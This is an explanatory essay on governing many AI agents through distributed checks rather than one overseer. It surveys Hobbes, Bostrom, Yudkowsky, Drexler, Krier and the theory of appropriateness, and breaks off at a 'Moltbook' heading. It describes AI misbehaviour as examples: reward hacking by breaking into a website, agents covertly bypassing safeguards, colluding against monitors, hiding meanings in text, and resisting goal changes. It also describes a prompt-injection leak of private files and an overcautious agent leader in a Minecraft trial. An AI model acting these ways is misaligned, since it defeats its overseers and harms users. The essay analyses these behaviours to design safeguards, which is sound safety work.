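# Governing many AI agents through distributed checks instead of a single overseer

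## What a single overseer is, and what would replace it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, usually with tools, over many steps. For example, an agent can find a flight, fill in the forms and pay, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about flights. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents. To be included, a product had to do most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls without help, change things outside the conversation, and handle instructions that left the details open. As the number of agents grows, they interact more with one another, and someone has to catch the ones that go wrong.

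The simplest way to govern many AI agents is to give one overseer, which may be a person, an institution or another AI system, the authority to watch them and correct or stop them. Everything then depends on that overseer, because nobody has the authority to correct its mistakes. With distributed checks, several parties can instead observe, challenge and limit one another, and none has the final word on everything. Commercial banks are governed in roughly this way. Auditors read a bank's books, regulators can fine it, depositors can withdraw their money, and courts can hear complaints against it. Each of these checks sometimes fails, so the system relies on them rarely failing at the same time.

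### The single overseer

The best-known case for a single authority is in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, the seventeenth chapter of *Leviathan*, by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1651). Hobbes argued that people would all be better off at peace, but that keeping a promise is dangerous when nobody punishes those who break theirs: "Covenants, without the sword, are but words." Gathering in large numbers does not help, because people who each follow their own judgment get in one another's way, and an alliance against a common enemy falls apart once the enemy has gone. Hobbes's remedy is for everyone to agree with everyone else to hand the right of self-government to one man or one assembly, the sovereign. The sovereign can have many members, but it needs a single will and enough force to frighten everybody into keeping their word.

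Hobbes also addressed the counterexample of bees and ants, which live together without a ruler. His main answer was that among insects the private good and the common good are the same, whereas people compete for rank and think they could govern better than whoever is in charge.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) applies the problem to AI agents. It imagines a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and come home with a catch, which raises the question of how many will turn back next time. Bariach and Law argue that agents from different companies will soon face similar situations, with no authority, fines or reputations to hold them to good behaviour. Hobbes feared the same mechanism, in which restraint tends not to last if it requires a sacrifice and those who refuse to make it keep what they gain.

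The singleton is a more general version of the sovereign. It is a single decision-making authority at the highest level, with no rival able to resist it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave it the power to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful AI system, or even a universally adopted moral code that its followers enforced. A singleton may contain a huge variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

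Bostrom saw a large advantage in such an authority because it could end arms races that no rival can end alone, and he thought one would more likely than not form eventually. But he also warned that with a singleton, "All the eggs are in one basket." When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and better ideas arrive from abroad. A bad singleton would have no such outside influences to correct it.

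Much early writing on AI safety expected one AI system to reach such a position. In an essay for the Cosmos Institute, AI governance specialist Séb Krier describes the assumption that there would be one decisively powerful agent and that its makers would have one chance to get it right. Before building it, they would therefore have to settle its alignment, the match between what an AI system does and what the people it serves or affects want.

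Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Engineers usually learn from failure, but nobody would survive to learn from a badly aligned system capable of killing everyone, so alignment has to work on the "first critical try". Practice on weaker systems helps only partly, because some problems, such as a system behaving well to deceive its testers, may appear only at high capability. One careful developer can't solve the problem by holding back, because Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leader could destroy the world, five other actors could too. The first aligned system would therefore have to perform a "pivotal use", an act large enough to prevent everyone else from building a lethal system. A developer whose system could do this would come close to being a singleton, at least for as long as the act took.

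In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a related reason why there would be only one chance. According to Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, he argued that an AI already in operation would resist attempts to change its final goals, so developers must choose those goals carefully before it starts operating.

Some researchers now dispute the forecast behind these arguments. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another. There would then be no single system to get right. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) goes further and calls the idea of one titanic mind almost certainly wrong, because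 intelligence has always grown through groups, language and institutions. That history is some evidence for this view, but it cannot rule out one developer pulling far ahead of the rest, in which case most of Yudkowsky's argument would still stand.

### Why divide power at all

A sovereign strong enough to keep the peace is also strong enough to abuse its subjects, and written limits on its power need someone to enforce them. James Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay defending the proposed United States constitution, sought a remedy in the structure of government. He argued that each branch should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. Officeholders also need the legal means and a personal motive to resist when another branch oversteps. Madison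 wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so that the system relies on rival interests rather than good character. He also considered protecting the weak through an authority independent of society, but thought this precarious because such an authority might side with the majority or turn on everyone.

The hardest part of Madison's test for AI to meet is having a separate will. An AI auditor fails the test, however capable it is, if the company it audits trains it, pays for it and can replace it.

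Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected to central planning on grounds that apply even to a planner with perfect motives. Much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns particular times and places, like a shipper's knowledge of which steamer is about to sail half empty. Statistics compiled for a central office have to group unlike things together, so they lose details that matter for the decision. Prices let people adjust to one another without orders from a central office. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

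AI may weaken Hayek's case. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI can codify know-how that only people on the spot used to have, and can process far more of it in one place. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with this, though they also discuss conditions that still favour decentralisation. Goldfarb, in a comment on their chapter titled *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that the possibility deserves attention. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, a central overseer of AI agents would know much more than Hayek's planner but be no more trustworthy. There would also be more reason for Madison's worry, since they expect that concentrated economic power can turn into concentrated political power.

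Prices also convey only some kinds of information. A rise in the price of tin signals scarcity, but someone has to check or complain to reveal that a supplier forged its inspection papers.

Polycentric governance is rule by several overlapping centres of authority, each with some independence. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied it in American police forces in the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge the many small departments around large cities because they thought bigger ones would be more efficient. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments serving similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and found no case in which a large centralised department did better than the smaller ones across their measures. Crime laboratories and radio services, however, worked better with only a few providers. Ostrom therefore argued that different tasks suit different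 scales, and that a town can buy a service from a larger provider and change the contract if it is dissatisfied. These departments all worked under state and federal law, so we can learn little from the studies about how several centres would manage without a higher authority.

Madison, Hayek and Ostrom were all writing about institutions. An institution, such as a court or a market, is a lasting set of roles and rules that shapes behaviour regardless of who fills the roles. Evans and colleagues give the example of a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles that different people can fill. They expect AI agents to need digital equivalents. Institutions draw on norms and sanctions. Norms are patterns of behaviour that a group encourages or discourages people from breaking. Sanctions are the rewards or penalties that others attach to behaviour, and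 the penalties range from a rebuke to a fine or exclusion.

Distributed checks require circulation, the movement of information, criticism, complaints and corrections among agents and people. If a cheated buyer tells nobody, nothing changes, but if the complaint reaches other buyers or a marketplace that can expel the seller, the seller has a reason to behave better.

### Three senses of "many"

People who discuss "many agents" tend to conflate how many AI systems exist, how many parties own them, and how many parties can stop them. These numbers can be very different.

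Suppose a freight company runs a thousand copies of one model. Some copies book shipments, some pay invoices, and some check the work of the others. The company owns all of them, and nobody outside it can switch any of them off. The copies are also weak checks on each other. If the model tends to accept a certain kind of forged invoice, the copy that pays and the copy that checks will probably both accept it. This is a correlated failure, in which several safeguards fail together because of a shared cause. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage of AI collectives that their members may be copies of a single model, which reduces misalignment within the group. That helps a team get work done, but it is a poor basis for mutual checks, which need members that notice and object to different things.

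Splitting up ownership of the agents does not necessarily prevent them from sharing the same blind spots. Ten freight companies with a hundred agents each may all rent the same model from the same developer. Staufer and colleagues found a similar pattern at the end of 2025, when nearly all of the 30 products they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They warn that a price change, outage or safety lapse at one supplier could affect many products at once.

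Even with the company as sole owner, several other parties could have the power to intervene. Its bank could freeze suspicious payments, ports could refuse its bookings, and a court could order it to halt. In real products, the means of stopping an agent are inconsistent. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way for users to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that run autonomously, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once.

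Outsiders are often worse placed than users, because they may not know that they are dealing with an AI. By default, 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of telling them, and six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary browser. A shop cannot turn away an agent that it takes for a human customer. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent.

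Bostrom's singleton is the largest-scale example of this. It could contain billions of agents, each with a different owner, and still no one could stop whoever is at the top.

### What distributed checks do not promise

People who favour distributed checks still want rules. Madison wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. Hayek assumed that somebody would plan, and insisted that his dispute was over whether one authority or many separate people should do it. Polycentric systems may also use central bodies to settle conflicts. People disagree about whether the checks must always have some final authority behind them.

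They also see value in training individual models well. Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards for networks of agents alongside safeguards for each agent. Bariach and Law call training safe agents essential, but still unsolved even for a single family of models. Krier considers model alignment necessary but arguably insufficient, because some developers will be careless or malicious and everyone else will have to deal with their agents. In the fishing story, better training means more boats turn back, but something else still has to deal with the boats that don't.

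Proposals for distributed checks differ a great deal in what they actually put in place, and four questions bring the differences out.

- What circulates? A log that only the operator can read does less than a complaint that reaches the injured party's bank.
- Who can check whom? A checker needs access to the evidence, and enough independence to report what it finds. If the checking runs in one direction only, the party at the end of the line goes unchecked.
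- Who can impose a cost? Detection without a sanction leaves the ten boats with their catch.
- Where can people step in? A person may approve each payment in advance, hear appeals afterwards, or hold nothing but a switch that turns everything off, and a person with only the switch will hesitate to use it over one forged invoice.

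## Drexler's open agency model: dividing large tasks among AI roles

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that very capable AI need not take the form of a single agent. He based this on how people make and use AI systems. Developers build systems that perform services, such as translating text. A system might translate better than any human without having plans for anything beyond the translation. Earlier writers had mostly pictured superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a mind with its own goals.

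Drexler called the end point of this trend comprehensive AI services, a collection of services that could perform nearly any task, including developing new services. General intelligence would be a property of the whole collection. Some services would be agents, but the scheme does not require an agent at the top. Even a runaway acceleration of AI research could come from many systems that each speed up part of the work, rather than from one agent that keeps rewriting itself. Drexler did not claim that this would make AI safe. He warned that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent or strengthen people who already mean harm.

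One of Drexler's arguments in 2019 was that packing varied abilities into one agent would be needlessly complicated. He later acknowledged that large language models weakened this argument, because a single model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still wanted to divide the work, even where one model could do all of it.

### Roles instead of a single agent

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) contrasts a unitary agent with what he calls an open agency. A unitary agent makes and carries out its own plans, which people may never see. In an open agency, several AI models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and people choose one. Further agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, and others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

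In this arrangement, a planning model receives its goal as an instruction and can later receive a different one, whereas a unitary agent might defend its goals against change. Tasks are also bounded by limits on time and money, which matters because open-ended goals can give an agent a motive to gather power. Plans have to be readable because a different component must carry them out, and Drexler suggested rejecting any that are poorly explained.

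One very capable model could in principle fill every role in an open agency. Drexler later called such arrangements role architectures and explained that they might be cheap, because two similar roles may need only different prompts and an extra cross-check takes computing time instead of a salary. Ideally, the model would start each job without any memory of earlier ones. Where a task needs lasting memory, Drexler wanted it stored in a form that people can inspect. He aimed for an organisation that could do ambitious work with models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

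Drexler's model suits work that already needs many skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He did not recommend it for tasks like playing a board game or driving a car, which a single agent may as well do because one person already does them alone.

### Planning a bridge

Suppose a county council wants a new road bridge over a river. Drexler named the roles without fixing exactly what each may see or do, but the council could fill them in like this:

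| Role | Sees | Produces | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers (several AI models) | The council's brief, site survey and traffic figures | Rival designs, with reasons and estimated costs | Choose a design or order materials |
| Critics (other AI models) | The designs, building code and flood records | A list of faults and a comparison of the designs | Rewrite a design or approve one |
| Council (people) | The designs, the critics' reports and residents' objections | A decision, with reasons | Waive the building code |
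| Budgeter (AI model) | The chosen design and suppliers' prices | A schedule, with a spending limit for each stage | Change the design or pay anyone |
| Builders (AI agents and human crews) | The work order for the current stage | Purchases, finished work and a record of both | Exceed the stage's limit or start the next stage |
| Auditors (AI models and a human engineer) | The design, invoices and measurements from the site | A report to the council after each stage | Give orders to the builders or take money from them |

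Suppose the cheapest design puts a pier where floods will wash away the riverbed. A critic with the flood records should notice. If it doesn't, a resident who remembers the last flood may object before the council decides. If the council approves the design anyway, the auditors compare the riverbed with the forecast after the foundations go in and before the council releases the money for the deck, when the loss is still one pier. A unitary agent that designed the bridge, ordered the steel and wrote the progress reports could make the same mistake, but nobody else would have had a chance to find it.

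The roles in the table have different information and authority, but that doesn't make their judgment independent. If one model fills all the AI roles, they are as open to correlated failure as the freight company's copies. Drexler asked for "diverse, independent" evaluation. To follow that advice, a council would need critics from a different developer, or at least critics with different training.

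Budgets create another difficulty. One reader of Drexler's post argued that even if every component is mostly well aligned, each faces strong pressure to win a larger budget. The agents that dig the foundations, for example, might exaggerate how hard the ground is. Another reader answered that each deception leaves a record, and that people will stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them. That only works if someone reads the records, so the table includes auditors who report to the council and take no money from the builders.

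The first reader also worried that an organisation waiting for human decisions would be too slow to stop a hostile AI. The second replied that AI models could make the choices as well, in real time, with perhaps ten to twenty times the computing hardware. This would solve the speed problem by removing the people whom Drexler wanted to make the main choices. His model is more useful for projects like building a bridge, where there is time for a council to meet, than for defence against a fast attack, which probably can't wait for human decisions.

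### Limiting the agents as well as the roles

In 2023 Drexler described language models as systems that have no goals and produce text on request. Developers have since trained them to work as agents. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, cites evidence that advanced models can covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend and bypass safeguards. The limits on a role may therefore have to work even when the model filling it tries to get around them.

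Drexler was content to put an arbitrarily capable model in a narrow role. Hyland and colleagues would rather narrow the agent too, by restricting what it knows, how much computing it can use and which tools it can reach. A narrow agent can still excel at its task, just as a calculator is close to perfect at arithmetic but can't prove a theorem. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system will have less general ability for the same amount of computing, but think being able to contain failures is worth it.

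In their example, an office assistant is a single agent that can read private files, browse untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company, so a malicious page may trick it into mailing the files to a stranger. Giving those three powers to different agents makes the leak much harder. The same reasoning supports separating the right to propose something from the right to approve it, as the council does with its bridge.

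Hyland and colleagues also warn that the scheme defeats its own purpose if one highly capable agent with access to everything assigns the tasks, because this orchestrator would be the kind of single powerful agent the scheme is meant to avoid. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates, using several that check one another, and passing safety-critical decisions to people.

### Krier's case for designing institutions

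In *Of Swarms and Sand Gods* (2026), Krier extends the idea from a single task to a world of agents with many owners. The essay treats alignment partly as a property of the rules and institutions around a model. Those rules apply within a product in which one agent delegates to others, within a company that has many such products, and between companies that have no reason to trust one another.

Krier's main example is reward hacking, in which an agent completes a task in a way that its makers did not want. Suppose an agent has to solve a security problem and instead breaks into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, to copy the answer. The usual remedy is to train away the agent's tendency to cheat. Krier would add a separate checker that accepts an answer only if the record of the work shows that the agent reached it by the intended route. This would stop such crude cheating,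 though Krier admits that subtler kinds would get through.

Krier sees three advantages in dividing the work among agents. The first is that the operator can inspect their messages. A single agent can keep a deception inside its own processing, but separate agents have to communicate, and the operator can record and limit what they send. Krier compares a firm that does business in hallway whispers with one that must put everything in writing. A written record helps only if someone can understand it, though, and agents may still hide meanings in innocent-looking text.

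Misconduct also requires several agents. Suppose a false invoice is paid only if three agents approve it, and each would do so one time in ten. If they err independently, the invoice is paid one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model and always err together, it is paid one time in ten, so the two extra agents add no protection.

The third advantage is that the parts are replaceable. An operator can swap an agent for another, copy it, or test it on invented tasks. An agent that can't tell a test from real work, or a colleague from its own duplicate, does best to behave as if someone is always watching. Krier puts this in terms of the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the sanction. If an agent gains 10 from a shortcut and loses 50 when sanctioned, the shortcut is worthwhile only while the chance of detection is below one in five.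 Raising that chance is expensive with human staff and much cheaper with software. But institutional design still relies on some alignment inside the model, because sanctions work only if the agent's behaviour responds to them, and training has to bring that about.

Krier also argues that rules can change faster than models. When a single agent shows a bad habit, its developer may need to retrain it, which is slow and expensive and may not help with the next one. The operator of a divided system can add a checker, withdraw a permission or audit more often, much as programmers update ordinary software.

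This advantage is largest inside one company, where a single operator sets the rules. Between companies, a new rule needs agreement from parties who may lose by it. But an operator who can rewrite everyone's permissions in an afternoon looks much like the overseer that distributed checks were supposed to replace. Krier raises this problem by asking who the designer is and whom these systems ultimately answer to, and notes that human institutions often decay until they no longer serve their purpose. In the bridge example, the council is elected and the courts can overrule it, but a company that runs ten thousand agents may have no equivalent.

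### Capable systems may collude

Critics of divided systems object that a clever enough agent will persuade or recruit whatever is supposed to check it. The worry has some basis, since experimenters have measured collusion among pricing agents in simulated markets.

Drexler replied in 2019 that collusion is fragile. Systems with different knowledge and roles have trouble keeping up a joint deception, particularly if critics compete to find faults and can't return favours because they remember nothing of earlier dealings. Krier adds that persuasion needs a channel, which a designer can narrow. A critic that may answer only yes or no has little room to negotiate. Krier compares expecting intelligence to defeat any check to expecting a fast car to get past a speed bump by accelerating.

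Governments already break up cartels by waiving the fine for a member that reports the others, and Krier would apply the same approach to AI agents. It works on companies because each wants to avoid a fine and suspects that its partners do too. That suspicion might not arise in the same way among copies of one model.

These replies are fairly convincing when one party designs all the communication channels. But agents with different owners who meet on the open internet can find other ways to communicate, and nobody can make all of them forget. Krier concedes that preventing collusion will need much more research.

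### Checkers may be weaker than what they check

Krier argues that a monitor can be less capable than the system it monitors. Otherwise, the strongest system would have no suitable monitor. Krier's reasons are that checking work is generally easier than producing it, and that a small model may only need to check one narrow part. Krier adds that several different small models can catch more problems than one can, while still costing less than a large model.

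In a bridge project, only some of the work is easier to check than to do. Working out the dimensions of a beam takes skill, but confirming that it can carry the stated load is a routine calculation. A forecast of traffic in thirty years is harder to check, because the checker has to judge the same uncertain things as the forecaster. Checking the parts can also miss a fault in the whole, since a deck can twist in a steady wind even if every cable and beam passes inspection.

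The people in the system have the same problem. If the council can't follow the engineering, its choice is only as good as the critics' reports. It can still ask rival critics to answer each other, roughly as judges do with expert witnesses, and insist on building in stages so that a wrong judgment shows up early.

### One agent may simply do the job better

Dividing a task among several agents adds messages, waiting and duplicated work. If a single agent is better and cheaper, most companies will use it, even if safety researchers recommend dividing the task.

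Whether a team or a single agent is better seems to depend on the task. Hyland and colleagues, summarising recent experiments, report that teams look more attractive when the work splits into parallel parts, involves exploration, or has distinct or opposing roles. A single agent may do better when the work is one long chain of reasoning or depends on considering everything together. Krier expects many customers to accept some loss of performance in exchange for reliability, as companies do when they put slow security software on every laptop.

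The SwarmWorld study by Pal, Wang and Buehler, published in August 2026, gives some evidence on what agents gain by working together. According to *SwarmWorld* (2026), a glossary entry from the technology research institute Envisioning, hundreds of identical language-model agents shared a simulated landscape, where they gathered materials, built devices and wrote the programs that ran them. The researchers then removed the agents and tested the devices in a simulator under disturbances the agents had never seen. For comparison, they had other agents work in isolation and kept the best result.

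The agents that shared a world produced a wider range of devices, and these coped better with disturbances, but the isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single strongest device. Stephen Downes's commentary on the study, *SwarmWorld* (2026), quotes the paper as calling this "a bounded form of swarm advantage". Nobody assigned roles, yet some agents became explorers and others builders or caretakers. They learned mostly by looking at what others had built, and less by exchanging messages.

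The experiment compared agents that share their work with agents that don't, so it is little evidence about whether a team beats one large agent with the same resources. It measured how well the devices worked and did not test safety. It does resemble Drexler's model in one respect, because the agents proposed designs but a simulator that none of them could influence determined whether the designs worked.

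A trial in the video game Minecraft went much worse. In October 2026 Y Combinator Labs, the research arm of a start-up investor, and the start-up Olam Labs put 50 agents into the game for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. All 50 ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that within 90 seconds they had cut down almost every tree within reach. After nightfall, monsters killed 22 characters before the twentieth minute. The characters came back at once and lost only their equipment, but the agents never returned to their earlier ambitions.

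One agent, Ada, had also become the colony's ruler by accident. Of the 49 other agents, 46 sent their first message to Ada, who was listed first in the directory, and she received 616 direct messages. According to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, Ada began to centralise decisions and others asked her permission before acting. She eventually ordered the colony to wait in lit shelters for safe tasks, and food ran short. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* recounts that four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat. After Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent and a third agent ate it, the colony held a review and required rations to be put in labelled chests. The number of messages mentioning throwing rose from 7 before the incident to 125 afterwards, of which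 85 were warnings.

The researchers recognised the pattern from coding agents, which also fixate on a step or a role and become overcautious when something looks risky. Still, this was one run with one model, as Berliner Zeitung points out. The colony also lacked most of what Drexler and Krier recommend. It had many permissions, but no critic assigned to tell Ada that hiding indoors was starving everyone. *A Society of Researchers* (2026), a proposal for organising large populations of AI research agents, predicts this kind of trouble when agents share an environment without institutions. They tend to herd, duplicate work and organise themselves in ways nobody intended. The paper proposes setting up roles, review, reputation and resource allocation explicitly.

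However, agents do not always need explicit roles. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes four agents that also received no roles, divided the work themselves and finished the game in about 27 hours, despite dying 605 times. They sent only 229 messages, or about two per agent per hour, against roughly 39 in the colony of fifty. The team was small and had one definite goal, to defeat a dragon, whereas an agent whose goal is "a thriving civilisation" cannot tell when it has done enough. A fifth agent watched for cheating and did not play, which is a simple version of Drexler's separate auditor.

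Teams of agents may not need a leader to work quickly. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced the main agent with a task queue and a shared record of findings. Agents claimed tasks when they were free and built on one another's results, and the system became faster and more accurate on long tasks. This removes the all-powerful orchestrator that worries Hyland and colleagues. But the gain comes from letting every agent read the others' findings, while Drexler and Krier rely partly on keeping agents apart for safety. A critic that has read the proposer's reasoning will work faster but is more likely to repeat the proposer's mistake.

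## The theory of appropriateness: social norms in place of shared values

Drexler and Krier would constrain agents by giving them separate roles and permissions. People seldom need such detailed arrangements. They lower their voices in a library without being told to, and raise them at a football match. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, try to explain how people manage this and argue that AI systems could learn to do it too.

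The theory of appropriateness treats "How can we live together?" as the fundamental political question. Its answer is appropriateness, a group's shared sense of which conduct, dress and speech suit an occasion. This shared sense helps people who want different things avoid many conflicts and settle others before they escalate. On this view, an AI system behaves acceptably if it does what suits the occasion, whether or not it shares anyone's ultimate goals.

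### What makes something a norm

The theory defines norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is behaviour that people repeat because others have done the same before. A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm when people across a whole society, most of them strangers to one another, conventionally approve of it or disapprove of its opposite. Not littering in parks is a norm because almost anyone might frown at a person who does. If one family expects its members to wash their hands when they come home, that is only a family convention, because strangers don't enforce it.

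A sanction can work without reaching the person it is about. Someone who tells friends that the president behaved disgracefully probably won't change the president's behavior, but the friends learn what their circle expects of presidents.

Norms also differ in whether anyone can put them into words. On a road with a 65 mph sign, drivers may expect one another to do 75, and they will honk at a slow driver. The posted limit is an explicit norm, and the faster speed is an implicit one. Developers can give an AI system an explicit norm by adding a sentence to its instructions. They have to teach it implicit norms, such as how familiar to be with a customer, through further training, which is slower and more expensive.

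Leibo and colleagues list several properties of appropriateness that a theory has to explain.

- **Context dependence.** A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be wrong coming from a technical support assistant, even if the same model runs both. Roles matter too, since people may mock their own father but take offence when a friend joins in.
- **Arbitrariness.** The group could have settled on something else, although its members may care intensely about what they did settle on. Religious dissenters once accepted persecution because they would not change the number of fingers they used to make the sign of the cross.
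- **Automaticity.** People usually follow norms without thinking about them. They have to deliberate mainly in unfamiliar settings, such as a foreign country.
- **Change.** A norm can last for decades and then shift quickly. In one experiment, a minority of about 25% was enough to bring a whole group over to its convention. Laws can also move norms, as happened with attitudes to gay marriage when American states legalised it at different times.

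Social norms can be arbitrary and can change, which makes it hard to set an agent's behaviour in advance. An agent cannot deduce an arbitrary norm from general principles, so it has to observe what the people around it do, and keep observing in case the norm changes.

### How prediction leads an agent to follow norms

The theory models a person as a language model with a memory. In its main example, Alice is hungry and likes apples, and Bob puts an apple and a banana on the table in front of her. She decides what to do as follows:

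1. She takes in the scene and recalls any memories that bear on it.
2. She answers two questions: what kind of situation is this, and what kind of person am I?
3. With those answers in mind, she predicts what a person like her does in a situation like this.
4. She does what she predicted and stores the episode in memory.

The questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. If Alice is thinking only of her hunger and her taste for apples, the most likely continuation of the story is that she eats the apple. If she remembers Bob asking her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. If she remembers a rule against eating apples, she takes the banana and avoids apples elsewhere too. In each case she continues the story in the way that best fits what came before, much as a language model continues a text, and she doesn't need to calculate a reward.

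Sanctions work through memory. Suppose Alice once heard a neighbour scold Carol for eating an apple. If p is the probability that Alice's model gives to an action, she is sensitive to the sanction when:

p(eat the apple | scene, memories with the scolding) < p(eat the apple | scene, memories without it)

The neighbour scolded only Carol, but Alice's behaviour changes as well.

An AI agent could pick up a local norm in the same way. For example, a purchasing agent might join an online market where agents label every price as firm or estimated. It sees many labelled prices, and sees one agent rebuked for leaving the label off. When it next quotes a price, it predicts that an agent in this market would add a label, so it adds one. Its quote then becomes a precedent for the next newcomer. Because it has seen an offender rebuked, it will probably rebuke offenders itself.

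Leibo and colleagues conjecture that established norms tend to persist and that newcomers tend to adopt them. To adopt a norm, a newcomer must be able to recognise a rebuke, and it must make predictions in roughly the same way as everyone else. Newcomers can learn bad norms this way too, so an agent that joined a market of forgers would learn forgery.

The model also shows why some norms are fragile. It treats a group as one large actor, so the chance that everyone complies is the product of the individual chances. If a task needs fifty agents to comply at once, and each independently does so 99% of the time, all fifty comply only about 60% of the time. The labelling norm is less fragile because the market can keep working after an unlabelled price appears if somebody objects to it.

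### The case against agreement on values

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, including Krier, use the theory to dispute a common aim of AI safety research. The title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge quilt out of unlike pieces rather than to seeing some deep truth more clearly.

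They object to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that unbiased people with enough time and information would eventually agree. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky imagined religious fundamentalists who are about to complete such an AI and ask themselves what they would say to an atheist in their position. In the story, the fundamentalists and the atheist accept each other's arguments, and neither side builds its own morality into the machine.

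Leibo and colleagues doubt that real disputes would end like this, because deep disagreements persist among people who are educated, well informed and free to think. Societies hold together anyway. Legislators who disagree about almost everything still pass laws, because they follow the legislature's procedures. People who lose in court usually comply, and they don't need to share the judge's values to do so. Some accept that the procedure was fair, some fear the police, and others benefit from the system as a whole or are used to it.

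Proponents of the theory of appropriateness conclude that a search for values everybody shares is likely to produce either principles too general to guide behaviour in any particular place or one group's morality imposed on the others. Even a goal as widely shared as preventing human extinction leads to disputes once it requires sacrifices, because people disagree about which sacrifices are acceptable and who should make them.

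Under the theory of appropriateness, AI systems would get more information about the setting they work in, and communities could adjust the norms of the systems they use. The systems would keep learning from approval and disapproval. Authority over them would be polycentric, divided among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. The developer of the underlying model could still set basic safety limits.

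The argument succeeds against the idea that a society needs shared values to function. It has less force against the axiom that people reasoning under ideal conditions would converge, since nobody has observed people reasoning under those conditions. Leibo and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing the axiom to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can adopt or reject and still get a consistent geometry. Much alignment research does not depend on the axiom. If an agent secretly deceives its own principal, something has gone wrong whether or not humanity could ever agree on its values.

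Some of the mechanisms that hold societies together also depend on force. One of the paper's own examples is the US federal government enforcing school desegregation on people who opposed it.

Leibo and colleagues expect power-seeking wherever many different agents interact. They see the danger as one agent, or one tight coalition, succeeding, so they would put more effort into monitoring and sanctions that stop anyone from becoming dominant, and less into perfecting each system's motives. For an AI powerful enough to manipulate or ignore feedback, they propose decentralised feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but they do not show how to build it. If Yudkowsky is right about how quickly one system could pull ahead, that system might soon have no reason to care about others' disapproval.

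Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, including Leibo, add in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that agents can cause harm together even when each does exactly what its principal wants. They imagine three competing booking agents in San Francisco that learn to make phantom reservations to guarantee their users a table. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner.

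This happens because developers usually train an agent as if the world would not react to it. In the standard mathematical model, fixed probabilities determine what follows from each action. Once the agent is in use, people and other systems adapt to it and those probabilities change. The more an agent exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the sooner the pattern disappears. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a society steers towards a good stable outcome when several are possible, and they want developers to design institutions along with agents. In the restaurant example, a deposit on every booking would make phantom reservations expensive without changing any agent's goals.

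The story is invented, but it shows a weakness in relying on each agent's alignment with its own user. It also shows a risk in relying on norms, because phantom booking could itself become the norm among booking agents.

### Moltbook as a test

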